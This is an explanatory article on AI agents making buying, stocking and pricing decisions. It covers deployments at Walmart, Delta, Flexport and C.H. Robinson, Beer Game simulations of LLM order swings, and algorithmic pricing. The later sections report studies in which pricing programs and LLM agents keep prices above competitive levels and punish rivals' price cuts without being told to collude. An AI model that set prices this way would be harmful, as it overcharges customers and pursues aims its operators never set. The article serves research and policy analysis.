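# AI agents as economic decision-makers in supply chains and markets: the risks, and how simulation can study them

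## Which economic decisions are firms handing to AI, and why might that be risky?

Firms have let software make some of their buying, stocking and pricing decisions for decades. The newest software to do this is the AI agent, a system that makes decisions and acts on them for a firm or a person. AI agents are usually built on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and responds to instructions by producing text, including text that expresses decisions. Economists and AI safety researchers study these agents as a group because an agent that does its job well can still contribute to a bad outcome once other firms' agents respond to it.

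At each step in a supply chain, an AI agent may now decide, or prepare the decision for a person, how much to order, at what price, from whom, and whom to serve when stock is short. Suppose a shop has 90 electric kettles left and sells about ten a day. Its wholesaler takes seven days to deliver, so about 20 will remain when a new batch arrives, and the shop has to choose how many to order. The wholesaler has to choose a price, which the shop may compare with another wholesaler's. If the wholesaler has 150 kettles and two shops have each asked for 100, it must also choose who gets less than they asked for. The wholesaler then reorders from the factory, which may need eight weeks, and the factory orders heating elements from its own suppliers.

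Supply-chain managers call each level (shop, wholesaler, factory, component maker) a tier, and they call the wait between ordering goods and receiving them the lead time. When the lead time is long, a buyer must predict demand weeks ahead. With each extra tier, the orders that reach the factory depend on one more firm's guess about how many kettles people want. Real chains are much deeper than this one. A modern technology product can have hundreds of thousands of components from ten thousand suppliers across half a dozen tiers, according to the CyberCat Institute's 2023 research proposal *AI Safety Meets Value Chain Integrity*, and the lack of a single five-dollar part can stop an assembly line.

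### How far deployment has gone by late 2026

Companies describe software that forecasts demand, moves stock, quotes prices and books freight. Their statements contain much less evidence of language-model agents choosing order quantities without a person checking.

Walmart told Supply Chain Dive that it forecasts demand with a neural network it built itself, and Amazon announced an AI forecasting model for its own supply chain in June 2025 (Fortune, 2025). These forecasts only inform whoever places the order, but Walmart's "Self-Healing Inventory" system acts automatically, rerouting excess stock to shops that need it. Walmart (2025) credits the system with savings of more than $55 million but does not explain how it calculated the figure. The company describes a smaller role for its "agentic" tools of the same year, which recommend next steps when staff ask which items arrived short. Walmart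 later described agents as "deciding where inventory lives" but said many of its assistants were "on a clear path toward greater autonomy", which suggests that their autonomy is still limited. The rerouting also takes place within one company, and choosing which Walmart shop gets the stock is much easier than choosing between two customers who compete with each other.

Delta Air Lines is the most public case of AI use in pricing, and its statements are hard to reconcile. On a 2025 earnings call, the airline's president, Glen Hauenstein, told investors that Delta used generative AI to determine some domestic fares, on 3% of its network, and aimed for about 20% by the end of that year. He also said the technology was still in a "heavy testing phase", Good Morning America reported. The software comes from Fetcherr, an AI pricing company. After three senators asked about it, Delta's head of external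 affairs, Peter Carter, replied in a published letter (Delta, 2025) that the software was a "decision-support tool" working on aggregated data, and that analysts "oversee and fine-tune the recommendations". Members of the House then complained, in a letter from the Office of Rep. Chuy García (2025), that Delta had failed to answer any of the senators' substantive questions.

Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, returned to the subject in 2026, saying he expected "better revenue decisions on how you manage different buckets" (Leff, 2026, *Delta Will Use AI To Cut Costs*). Buckets are batches of seats on sale at a given fare. Leff, a travel blogger, reads this as a plan to replace slow human decisions with constant machine-made ones. Bastian's own words are milder, since he also said that AI would make Delta's people "smarter and better". Carter did not say how often analysts overrule the software,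 which would settle much of the dispute. If they accept nearly every recommendation, the software is in practice setting the fare.

Freight companies are more forthcoming. C.H. Robinson, a large American logistics firm, says its agents have produced over 80,000 price quotes for more than 3,600 customers. Each quote takes two or three minutes, whereas a quote for an ocean shipment used to take up to three days, according to Logistics Update Africa's *C.H. Robinson launches AI agents to reduce global freight delays*. Flexport, a freight forwarder (a firm that arranges shipments for other companies), may have gone further. According to *Flexport's New AI Doesn't Talk to Customers*, a blog post by the software vendor GoFreight, an agent now powers all of Flexport's ocean pricing, though this claim is second-hand.

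Flexport's own statements are more about buying than pricing. One of its agents looks for shipments going the same way at the same time and pools them in a single container. Flexport's *AI agents that automate customs, cut costs, and remove friction* describes recommendations that appear on its platform "for approval and execution", so the customer makes the final decision. Customers can also write routing rules, including which carriers to use, and the platform applies them to every later shipment.

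In November 2026 Flexport opened its platform to its clients' AI agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to outside software. Newsroom America's *Flexport Opens Its Freight Platform to AI Agents With MCP* (2026) relays the company's announcement that an agent running on Claude, ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot or Muse can search rates, book freight at a negotiated rate without anyone opening the platform, and return a booking number and transit time. This is the closest of these examples to a language-model agent spending a firm's money, although the parties have already agreed the rate. Flexport has not said how many clients let their agents book without asking first.

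Vendors and consultants describe handing more decisions to AI than the companies that use the tools do. project44 (2026), which sells logistics software, markets an agent that automates choosing carriers, comparing rates and negotiating, "while keeping teams in control". Roy and Das (2026), in *When AI Agents Drive Logistics Operations*, expect a freight buyer's own agent to take over the buying. They note that buyers now fill in each carrier's own form and line up the quotes by hand. Both are consultants at IBM and have such projects to sell.

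### What language models change

Researchers have studied software agents for supply chains for over twenty years. Starting in 2003, the Trading Agent Competition held a yearly supply-chain game in which programs ran competing makers of personal computers. Each program bought components, scheduled a factory and bid for customers' orders. The organisers fixed in advance every kind of message a program could send and every action it could take, and a program built for the game could do nothing outside it.

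Language models loosen that restriction. C.H. Robinson describes using AI agents to price a shipment from Shanghai. One agent works out which of the city's two ports the customer means. The 43 terminals there charge different fees, which change constantly, so another agent checks their websites every day and monitors incoming emails for fee notices. Before older software could use this information, a person had to enter it into structured fields.

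According to *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), developers are aiming for agents that take a general instruction, such as making $1 million on a retail website from a $100,000 investment, and then form and carry out a plan that requires dealing with other parties. Hadfield and Koh advise against simply relabelling existing economic models, which assume that decision-makers pursue an objective as well as they can, to describe these agents. A developer cannot write down everything an agent should want, just as two firms cannot write a contract that covers every event, so "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". The experimental evidence they cite is also mixed. In one study, language models chose much as textbook economics predicts, but another challenges the idea that the models have stable preferences at all.

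A traditional reorder rule, such as "when stock falls below 80, order 100", is crude, but a manager can read it and work out what it will do in any week. An AI agent that reads emails and weighs the news can cope with events the rule's author never thought of, such as a port strike, but the manager can no longer work out in advance what it will order.

### Prices, repeated games and learning programs

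In a hypothetical market, two wholesalers sell similar kettles that cost them $10 each. Each wholesaler sells 22,000 kettles a week, minus 2,000 for every dollar of its own price, plus 1,000 for every dollar of its rival's price. If both charge $14, each makes a profit of $32,000 a week, and neither can earn more by changing only its own price, so $14 is the competitive price, which economists also call the Nash price. A single owner of both businesses would charge $16, the monopoly price, and make $36,000 a week from each. Any price held above $14 is called supracompetitive.

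In a single week $16 does not last. A wholesaler that drops to $14.50 while its rival stays at $16 earns $40,500, so each has a reason to undercut. But the two meet again every week, in what game theorists call a repeated game, and each can answer today's price with tomorrow's. Suppose the rival reacts to undercutting by going down to $14 for good. The undercutter has then gained $4,500 once and loses $4,000 in every later week. Whether that is worth it depends on the discount factor, written δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of a dollar earned next week. The high price holds if

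4,000 × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 4,500,

which works out at δ of about 0.53 or more. For most firms a dollar next week is worth almost a dollar now, so impatience is not what keeps prices down in this market. The harder part is for both sides to arrive at $16, and at the threat behind it, without talking. When rivals manage this, keeping prices high by responding to one another's prices without an agreement or any communication, economists call it tacit collusion.

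Much of the research on whether software can do the same uses Q-learning, an older learning method that keeps a table of how well each action has paid in each situation. Here a situation *s* might be last week's two prices, and an action *a* the price to charge now. The entry Q(*s*, *a*) is the program's running estimate of present and future profit. After each week it updates the entry:

new Q(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old Q(*s*, *a*) + α × [profit this week + δ × best Q in the new situation]

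The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the latest week gets relative to earlier weeks. The program usually picks the price with the highest entry in its table but occasionally tries another at random. It starts with no information about kettles or rivals and may need many thousands of rounds to settle. A language-model agent doesn't need a table. It can set a price in the first week from a written description of the market, drawing on whatever its training text contained about pricing, including textbook accounts of collusion.

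Researchers put both sorts of program into agent-based simulations, computer models in which many decision-makers follow their own rules and their interactions produce the market outcome. A decision-maker can be anything from a one-line reorder rule to a language model. In a working system of AI agents, like the one Flexport has opened, a booking moves a real container and somebody pays for it, whereas in a simulation the customers, the warehouse and the money are all code. A researcher can therefore repeat the same year of trading a hundred times, changing one thing between runs. A firm cannot learn how rivals' agents will react to its own by testing it on last year's sales data. Hadfield and Koh warn that even slight differences between human and AI behaviour can grow once everyone adjusts to everyone else, and they find few tests that measure how agents perform alongside others.

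### The expected gains and three worries

There is a serious case for these systems. A shipper who gets a quote in three minutes can catch an earlier sailing, and less stock spoils when it is sent to the right shop. Hadfield and Koh expect agents to cut the cost of doing business substantially by researching the market and checking prices on their own, which should make it easier for a small shop to leave an expensive wholesaler. Leff argues that even individually tailored air fares could be lower for many travellers, because an airline that overcharges someone invites a rival to undercut it. The evidence for measured gains is weaker than these arguments. Flexport (2026) claimed that its container agent saved an average of 10% on freight costs, while its product page advertises "up to 10%", and both figures come from the seller.

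AI agents that order stock could make supply chains unstable. A shop's agent might mistake one busy week for a trend and order extra kettles. The wholesaler's agent sees the larger order and adds a margin of its own, so the factory's orders rise far more than customer demand did. Human buyers do this too, as a classroom exercise called the Beer Game has long shown, so the risk depends on whether AI agents make the swings smaller or larger than human buyers do.

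Another risk is high prices. If two wholesalers each tell an agent to maximise profit, both could end up charging $16, even though nobody at either firm proposed that price.

The remaining worry is that firms will no longer make decisions independently. The shop, both wholesalers and the factory may all rely on the same model from the same developer. Hadfield and Koh point out that copies of one agent may make correlated mistakes, both within and across firms. Errors partly cancel out when a hundred buyers misjudge demand separately, but not when they all make the same misjudgement.

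The CyberCat Institute, which builds mathematical models of games, combined these worries in its 2023 proposal into the argument that AI undermines the individuality of economic decision-makers. It proposed to study these concerns by simulating markets and supply chains in which advanced AI systems make the decisions.

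## What happens when AI agents place the orders in a supply chain?

Researchers can test whether AI agents make order swings larger or smaller by having them play the classroom Beer Game. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, which pass a single brand of beer down the chain. Each week, every player ships what it can to the tier below and then decides how many cases to order from the tier above, or how many to brew if it runs the factory. Players see their own stock and incoming orders, and they may not talk to one another. In one common version, an order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the beer takes two more weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case of backlog, meaning beer owed but not yet shipped, costs $1 a week. The team tries to minimize the chain's total cost.

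In the standard game, customers buy four cases a week for four weeks and eight a week from then on, yet the orders swing for months. According to Lee (1997), orders always vary more at an upstream tier than at the tier below it, whether the players are students, managers or analysts. Executives at Procter & Gamble named this the bullwhip effect after noticing that shoppers bought Pampers diapers at a fairly constant rate while retailers' orders fluctuated, and wholesalers' orders to the company fluctuated even more.

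### How sensible orders turn into large swings

A shop can start a bullwhip even with a sensible ordering rule. Suppose it normally sells 100 kettles a week and forecasts sales as the average of the last five weeks. Every week it orders enough to bring its stock, counting kettles already on the way, up to two weeks of forecast sales, or 200. Then customers buy 150 in one week. The average rises to 110 and the target to 220, so the shop orders 170 kettles, 150 to replace those it sold and 20 to reach the new target.

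The wholesaler uses the same rule. It receives an order for 170 where it expected 100, raises its own target, and orders 198. The distributor orders 237 and the factory makes 292, all because customers bought 50 extra kettles. Five weeks later the busy week drops out of the shop's average. Its target falls back to 200, it orders only 80, and the tiers above cut their orders even more sharply.

Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, measured how much variability a retailer of this kind adds. Their book chapter, *The Bullwhip Effect*, gives this lower bound:

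variance of orders / variance of demand ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

Here p is the number of weeks in the average, and L is the lead time, counted so that an order placed at the end of one week and received at the start of the next has L = 1. With L = 2 and p = 5, the bound is 1 + 0.8 + 0.32 = 2.12, so the variance at least doubles. Compounding 2.12 over four tiers gives about 20.

The formula requires customer demand to be independent from one week to the next, and the retailer to use a moving average and order up to a target, as the kettle shop does. The retailer must also be able to return unwanted stock for free, because the rule sometimes calls for a negative order. Chen and colleagues report simulations in which this last assumption made little difference. The bound is exact if the retailer keeps no safety stock beyond its forecast.

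The formula also covers only one retailer and its supplier. The orders that reach a wholesaler are not independent, since a large order now makes a small one more likely five weeks later. If all four tiers follow the kettle shop's rule, an exact calculation gives a variance about 38 times as large, so 20 is a lower bound. The Beer Game also does not meet the formula's conditions, because its demand jumps once and nobody can return beer. The formula therefore explains why orders swing, but it cannot be used to predict a team's score.

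Averaging over 20 weeks instead of five lowers the bound to 1.22 per tier, or about 2.2 over four tiers, but the shop then reacts slowly when demand really changes. A shop that never updated its target would order what it had sold and add no variability.

Croson and Donohue (2003), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, studied people playing a simple supply chain game and attributed part of the effect to players who gave too little weight to beer they had ordered but not yet received. For example, a player with empty shelves orders 20 cases, sees nothing arrive, and orders 20 more. Letting people see one another's stock reduced the swings in orders but did not remove them, according to the summary in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which repeats the experiment with language models.

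### AI agents against student teams

The most detailed test of AI agents had a language model play all four roles and compared its costs with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who played the same game in teams. Each agent received a description of its costs, delays and current stock and replied with the number of cases to order. The researchers ran each setup 30 times. The table gives the average cost of a 20-week game in dollars, first with no help and then with one change at a time.

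| Model | No help | Budget limit | Told customer demand | Reworded goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,608 | 1,765 | 2,620 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 2,080 | 1,235 | 1,559 | 1,758 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 728 | 708 | 678 | 1,236 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,351 | 4,383 | 3,956 |

The student teams' costs averaged 3,207. Without any help, GPT-5 mini's costs were a third lower than that average, while the older GPT-4o mini's were more than double it. Microsoft's Phi-4 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 could not play reliably, breaking basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases.

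The averages overstate how well the agents did compared with people. Four of the 11 student teams had costs between about 4,700 and 8,800, which raised the human average. The median team's costs were 1,735, and seven of the 11 teams beat GPT-5 mini's average. The human average also excludes a twelfth team, whose costs reached 208,920. GPT-5 mini on its own had a better average than the students mainly because it avoided the very high costs of the worst teams. With a budget limit, it did slightly better than the median team, and Llama 4 Maverick did much better.

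The budget limit capped what each agent could spend over the game. Agents that ran out of stock tended to place enormous orders, and the cap prevented this. In a later set of runs, the researchers set the cap at twice total customer demand, which they knew because they had written the demand themselves. A real firm would have to estimate demand, and a cap set too low could block the large order that a genuine surge requires.

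Telling every agent what customers had bought that week also cut costs for all four models. This fits the kettle example, where the wholesaler mistakes the shop's order for real demand. When the agents also received five weeks of demand history and an analysis of its volatility, GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 69%, but more advanced models did worse than when they knew only the current week's demand. Data on stock levels and beer in transit, which usually help people, did little to help the agents and often made the bullwhip worse.

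Rewording the goal had the least predictable effect. The researchers replaced "minimize total costs" with an instruction to minimize a weighted average of backlog and holding costs, and GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 44%. They call the effect on more advanced models negligible, but in their results GPT-5 mini's costs rose by 22% and Llama 4 Maverick's fell by 15%. A firm that changes one sentence in its agent's instructions would need to retest the agent.

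An early summary of the work put the largest saving over human teams at 67%, and the current one puts it at 80%. Llama 4 Maverick achieved the first figure and Qwen2.5 3B, by far the smallest model in the table, achieved the second. Both had a budget limit and knew customer demand. Qwen's success fits poorly with the researchers' view that strong reasoning matters most. In this game, an agent that just passed on each order it received would create no bullwhip and could do fairly well, so a low cost does not prove that a model understands inventory.

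### The same agents, the same demand, different orders

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent can give different answers to the same question. A manager who sees only average costs would miss the effect of this randomness. The researchers measured that effect in a longer, 25-week version of the game, again with 30 runs per setup. The table shows each model's average cost, the standard deviation as a percentage of that average, and the cost of its worst run.

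| Model, with no help | Average cost | Spread between runs | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 45% | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 52% | 8,912 |

Human teams averaged 6,739 in games of this length, but that average comes from only six teams. GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than twice its average, even though the market had not changed.

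The researchers call the growth of these differences agent bullwhip. To measure it, they take one week of the game, collect the orders that one tier placed in that week in every run, and calculate their variance. They then divide by the same variance for the tier below:

Ψₖ(t) = variance across runs of tier k's order in week t / variance across runs of tier k−1's order in week t

If the wholesaler's orders in week 15 have a variance of 6 across runs and the retailer's have a variance of 2, then Ψ is 3. Any value above 1 means the differences between runs grow up the chain. Agent bullwhip can also develop over time, when the variance at a single tier rises from one week to the next. The ordinary bullwhip effect compares how much each tier's orders vary from week to week within one run, so a chain could have a large ordinary bullwhip effect and still produce identical orders in every run.

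When Qwen-3 4B agents played, the retailer's orders in week 15 hardly differed between runs, the wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. Each tier's orders also became less consistent as the game went on, even though the agents received feedback about their costs. An unusually large order in week 3 leaves a tier with too much stock in week 6, which changes what its agent orders next.

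Order variance therefore has two sources, which the researchers separate by writing D for the history of customer demand and q for an order:

Var(q) = Var(E[q | D]) + E[Var(q | D)]

The first term, the demand-driven part, measures how much the average order, taken over many runs, differs between demand histories. The second term, the decision-driven part, is the variation that remains between runs when demand is exactly the same. To isolate it, the researchers had customers buy four cases every week. Orders still differed substantially between runs, and the differences were still larger further up the chain.

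A simplified mathematical model shows why small inconsistencies become large. Suppose each tier aims for stock equal to θ weeks of forecast orders and gives the latest order a weight of λ in its forecast, but its target each week also contains a random error with variance σ². If an agent aims three cases too high this week, it orders three too many now and, once it returns to the right target, three too few next week. The error therefore enters the orders twice. After k tiers, the decision-driven variance is at least

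2σ² × (1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γᵏ⁻¹), where Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ).

With θ = 2 and λ = 0.2, Γ is about 1.98, and the variance over four tiers is at least 29σ². If each agent's target is typically off by one case, the factory's orders typically vary by more than five cases, even though customers buy the same amount every week. Slower forecasts reduce this variation less than they reduce the ordinary bullwhip. When λ is close to zero, Γ is close to 1 and demand swings hardly grow, but the agents' errors still produce a variance of about 8σ² by the fourth tier.

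### Voting, training and spending limits

A common way to make a language model more consistent is to ask it the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. The researchers tried this with 10 and then 100 answers per decision, but the orders still varied widely between runs, and some were still extreme.

They blame the model's lack of a stable ordering policy. It overreacted to backlogs and ignored beer already on its way, and a hundred answers from the same model can all contain the same mistake. That doesn't fully explain the spread, since a bad rule applied consistently would produce the same orders in every run. The model's answers must also have varied enough for the most frequent one to keep changing. The noise left after the vote then grows up the chain. In the example above, a vote that removed 90% of each agent's error variance would still leave the factory with almost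 three times the variance that a single agent's target had before voting.

Further training with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own decisions, worked much better. Copies of Qwen-3 4B played groups of simulated games with randomly varying demand. After each group, the training algorithm compared each tier's costs from a given week onward with the same tier's costs in the other games, then adjusted the model to make the orders that led to lower costs more likely. Data from all four tiers trained one shared model. Each tier then used its own copy, with access only to its own stock and orders.

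Training cut the average cost from 1,585 to 952 in the standard 25-week game, which has a different demand pattern from the training games. The spread between runs halved to 13%, and the worst run cost 1,353, less than the untrained model's average. No trained agent at any tier ordered 100 cases or more. Because training the model to manage stock removed so much of the variation, randomness in its wording was not the whole problem.

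A budget limit cut the untrained model's average cost by 22% and the cost of its worst run by 45%, and it reduced the spread in its costs from 26% to 12%. This made costs about as consistent as training did, but the average cost was higher. Using both brought only a small further gain. A budget limit also works with models that customers are not allowed to retrain, which makes it the easier choice for most firms.

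When the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory each trained their own model on their own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. The researchers conclude that good training needs cost information from the whole system, but their experiment does not quite establish that. In the most successful version of the shared training, each decision was also judged on its own tier's later costs, so pooling the four tiers' experience in a single model may have mattered more than knowing the total cost.

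Either way, the remedy is hard to apply between independent firms. A retailer that owns its warehouses could train agents for both its shops and its warehouses. But an independent shop and a wholesaler would first have to pool their records and agree to use the same model, and the shop may have good reasons not to show a supplier how much it sells.

### Do other experiments agree?

Other researchers have also found the ordinary bullwhip effect in AI agents, even when demand should be easy to handle. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested two DeepSeek and two GPT models in 20-week games, with 32 runs per setup. Customer demand varied randomly between 0 and 8 cases around a constant average, and each agent tried to minimise its own costs. Order variance rose by 74% to 82%. The stronger reasoning models had lower costs and steadier orders, but their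 bullwhip was about the same size. Under the same conditions, a simple rule that tracked average demand produced no statistically significant bullwhip.

Jiang and colleagues think these results show that the agents are short-sighted like people, but much less erratic. The claim that they are less erratic needs the same caution as the comparison with the Georgia Tech students. In one human experiment, order variance averaged 8,434, compared with 39 for agents using DeepSeek-V3, but the medians were 20 and 19. The human average was so high because a few people placed extreme orders. The typical person's orders varied about as much as the typical agent's.

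The evidence conflicts on whether agents should see one another's stock. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, sharing stock and backlog data significantly reduced order variance for all four models, but in the comparison with students, sharing such data often made results worse. The studies used different models, instructions and demand, any of which could explain the conflict. A firm therefore cannot safely assume that sharing data would help its own agents.

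Results also depend on the software around the model, and the method that works best with one model can be the worst with another. *EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of organising an AI agent's reasoning, such as having it criticise its own answer or having several copies discuss the decision. The agent ran only the retailer, while fixed formulas ran the other three tiers. Discussion led to the lowest total cost of the nine methods with DeepSeek-V3 (about 19,400) but the highest with GPT-4.1 (about 54,700).

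Giving agents more autonomy seems to help upstream tiers of a supply chain and hurt downstream ones. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, found this pattern when they scored how independently agents acted in a simulated Beer Game, though autonomy was only weakly linked to costs.

Cooperation may also cause problems. In *The Collaboration Paradox*, Dhar (2025) reports that agents designed to collaborate hoarded stock and served customers worse than a fixed reorder rule did. But Dhar replaced the language model's answers with fixed code in the main strategy experiment, so this is weak evidence about how language models behave. The hoarding may have come from the ordering procedure Dhar gave the agents.

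### What the Beer Game leaves out

The Beer Game has one product, one firm at each tier and no prices, so an agent cannot switch suppliers, haggle or go bankrupt. But in two of the settings in *AIM-Bench* (2025), which tests language models as inventory managers, a buyer can also order from a second, faster supplier. Real buyers handle thousands of products, and an agent's mistake on one could use up the money or warehouse space it needs for another.

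The Beer Game is incomplete even as a model of the bullwhip effect. Chen and colleagues list five causes of the effect, taken from earlier work by Lee and two co-authors. The game includes forecasting and lead times but leaves out the other three. Firms often order in large batches to save on delivery, so their suppliers get one huge order and then none for weeks. Firms also stock up when a supplier cuts its prices, and they exaggerate their orders when they expect a shortage.

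This last cause depends on rivalry between buyers. In the earlier example, a wholesaler has 150 kettles and two shops want 100 each. Suppose it divides its stock in proportion to their orders. If both shops order 100, each gets 75. If one orders 200 instead, it gets 100 and its rival gets 50. An AI agent instructed to keep its own shop's shelves full therefore has an incentive to order 200, and so does the agent at the other shop. If both do, the wholesaler receives orders for 400 kettles when customers want 200, and it may pass the inflated figure on to the factory. None of these experiments can show whether AI agents would do this, because each supplier in the Beer Game has only one customer and the players are supposed to keep costs down for the whole chain.

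## Do AI pricing agents keep prices high without being told to?

Players in the Beer Game don't set prices, so researchers who study pricing use a different simulation. Two sellers with similar products each choose a price, see how much they sold, and choose again, for hundreds to millions of rounds. The sellers are programs whose only goal is to earn as much as possible, and the researchers check whether they settle at the competitive price or above it. Several of the main experiments use the same market, so their results are directly comparable.

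### The standard test market

Each customer in this market buys from seller 1, buys from seller 2, or buys nothing. The fraction who choose seller 1 follows a formula that economists call logit demand:

share₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, and 2 is the quality of each product, measured in the same units as price. The 1 at the end represents buying nothing, which has a quality of 0. The 0.25 controls how sensitive customers are to price. If it were smaller, more of them would switch sellers over a small difference in price. Each unit costs the seller 1, so the seller's profit per potential customer is (price − 1) × share.

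| Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Seller 1's share | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 47% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 36% | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 62% | 0.41 | 0.20 |

The competitive price is about 1.47. A single owner of both products would charge about 1.92 and earn about 50% more, and the share of customers who buy nothing would rise from 6% to 27%.

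If one seller charges 1.92, the other does best in that round by charging about 1.66, which raises its profit from 0.337 to 0.412. If the rival responds by charging 1.47 permanently, the undercutter gains about 0.074 once but then earns about 0.115 less in every later round. By the same calculation as in the kettle market, this threat deters undercutting if the discount factor is about 0.39 or more. The threshold for the kettle sellers was 0.53, so a high price is easier to sustain here.

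The calculation shows that the threat would work, but two programs could also charge 1.92 without any threat, perhaps because neither has found that 1.66 is more profitable. Customers pay the same either way, but a high price that results from a mistake would fall as soon as one firm bought better software, while one backed by a threat could last. Economists therefore distinguish high prices, which are an outcome, from collusion, a strategy that rewards a rival for keeping its price up and punishes it for cutting.

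The phrase "algorithmic collusion" blurs this distinction. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), for example, uses it for any price above the competitive level. To test for collusion in the narrower sense, researchers wait until prices have settled, force one program to cut its price, and watch how the other responds. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) repeats this test and stresses that high prices alone do not prove collusion.

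### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

The current debate began with *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), in which Q-learning programs set prices. The programs could not communicate, yet they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, a limited period of punishment followed, and then prices gradually returned to the high level. The result held when sellers had different costs or demand, when the number of sellers changed, and under several kinds of uncertainty.

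Researchers usually report such results as a profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0 means the sellers earn only the competitive profit, and a gain of 1 means they earn as much as a monopolist would. In the standard market, an average profit of 0.32 is a gain of about 0.85.

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, rebuilt the experiment with a range of production costs. Each program could choose among 20 prices and remembered both prices from the previous round. At first it nearly always picked a price at random, but after a million rounds it did so only about 2% of the time. Average profit gains were between 0.70 and 0.87, broadly similar to earlier results. The programs had learned a collusive strategy as well as high prices. When the researchers forced one program to cut its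 price to roughly the competitive level, its rival cut its price too, and both prices then climbed back.

### Would separately trained programs collude?

In both experiments, the two programs learned by playing against each other. Rival firms would normally train their software separately before using it, because charging random prices to real customers is expensive. Eschenbaum and colleagues imitated this by training many pairs of programs and then matching programs from different pairs. The pairs had trained under identical conditions apart from the random numbers, but prices still fell to the competitive level on average after this rematching. If the new rival also had different production costs, the profit gain fell by an average of 72%.

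The programs had learned strategies that worked only with their original partners. Two pairs might settle at the same high price, but one would punish a price cut briefly and the other at length, and their prices would return to the high level through different sequences. A program paired with a new partner therefore faced a series of prices it had not been trained to handle. When the programs updated their tables during the new match, prices eventually became fairly high again, but only after a very large number of rounds.

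Eschenbaum and colleagues found a way to keep prices high when programs were paired with new rivals, at least at some cost levels. They gave each program only its own last price as input. But once such a program has stopped learning, it cannot respond to a rival's price, so it cannot punish a rival for cutting prices. The high prices in this version therefore do not come from a collusive strategy.

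Slow learning is another obstacle. With 20 possible prices for each seller, a program's table has 400 situations with 20 choices in each, or 8,000 entries, and the program must revisit them many times. On average, the programs needed more than two million rounds to settle, which would take over 200 years for a shop that changed its price every hour. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel raised the problem of long and costly training in 2022, and it remains one of the main reasons to doubt that Q-learning would lead to collusion in practice.

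*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) tested a more advanced type of pricing program in the same kind of market and found that in some runs it learned to collude much sooner. The paper attributes part of the delay in learning to rivals that are still picking prices at random. They do not punish anyone, so there is no threat to learn about. Firms already use various kinds of pricing software, and the paper cites data on German petrol stations as field evidence of higher margins.

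### Could the high prices be a mistake?

The economists Abada and Lambin argue that seemingly collusive prices can result from faulty exploration, in which programs try too few alternatives. Suppose two Q-learning programs both charge 1.92. Each may have last tried 1.66 in an early round when its rival happened to charge very little, so its table lists 1.66 as a bad choice. If neither program tries 1.66 often enough to correct that entry, both will stay at 1.92. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that other researchers have found no collusion among Q-learning programs that explore enough, and that there is little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

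An experiment with a different learning method shows that this kind of mistake can last a very long time. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested seven standard learning programs in a market with identical products, where the cheaper seller gets every customer. One of them, UCB, favours prices that have paid well or that it has rarely tried. It learns only from its own profits and has no rule for punishing a rival. After ten million rounds, two UCB programs were still charging nearly the highest price customers would accept. Going by the paper's figures, switching to the best single price would have raised each program's profit by about 90% on average.

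In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues respond to similar criticism from Asker, Fershtman and Pakes. They argue that the result depends on how a program explores, and that Q-learning programs that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies, whereas their critics' programs explored mechanically. The forced price cuts support them, since a program that had overlooked the lower price would have no reason to punish a rival and then return to the high price. The critics are right that a high price alone does not show collusion, and the retaliation seen so far comes from programs facing the partner they trained with.

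### Language models reach high prices within 300 rounds

Language models avoid the training problem because they can set a sensible price from the first round. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put them in the standard market. The August 2026 version adds newer models and further tests.

Each agent receives its own production cost and a price above which nobody would buy. It also sees both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, along with its own sales and profits. It is not given the demand formula or told that its rival is a program. The model has no memory between rounds, so the agent writes down its plans and insights and rereads them before choosing the next price. It can communicate with its rival only through prices, whereas agents in some business simulations can also send messages.

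Before running the two-seller market, the researchers tested whether each of five models could set a good price with no competitor. Only GPT-4 found the monopoly price, and it did so in all three of its runs. This makes it less likely that GPT-4's high prices in the main experiment came from an inability to set good prices.

In the main experiment, the researchers gave GPT-4 agents one of two written prompts. Both made long-run profit the top priority, and neither mentioned cooperation. In the "profit prompt", the researchers repeated this goal and warned against "actions which undermine profitability". In the "undercutting prompt", they encouraged the agent to try risky or aggressive prices and noted that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". They ran each prompt 21 times for 300 rounds and measured prices over the last 50 rounds.

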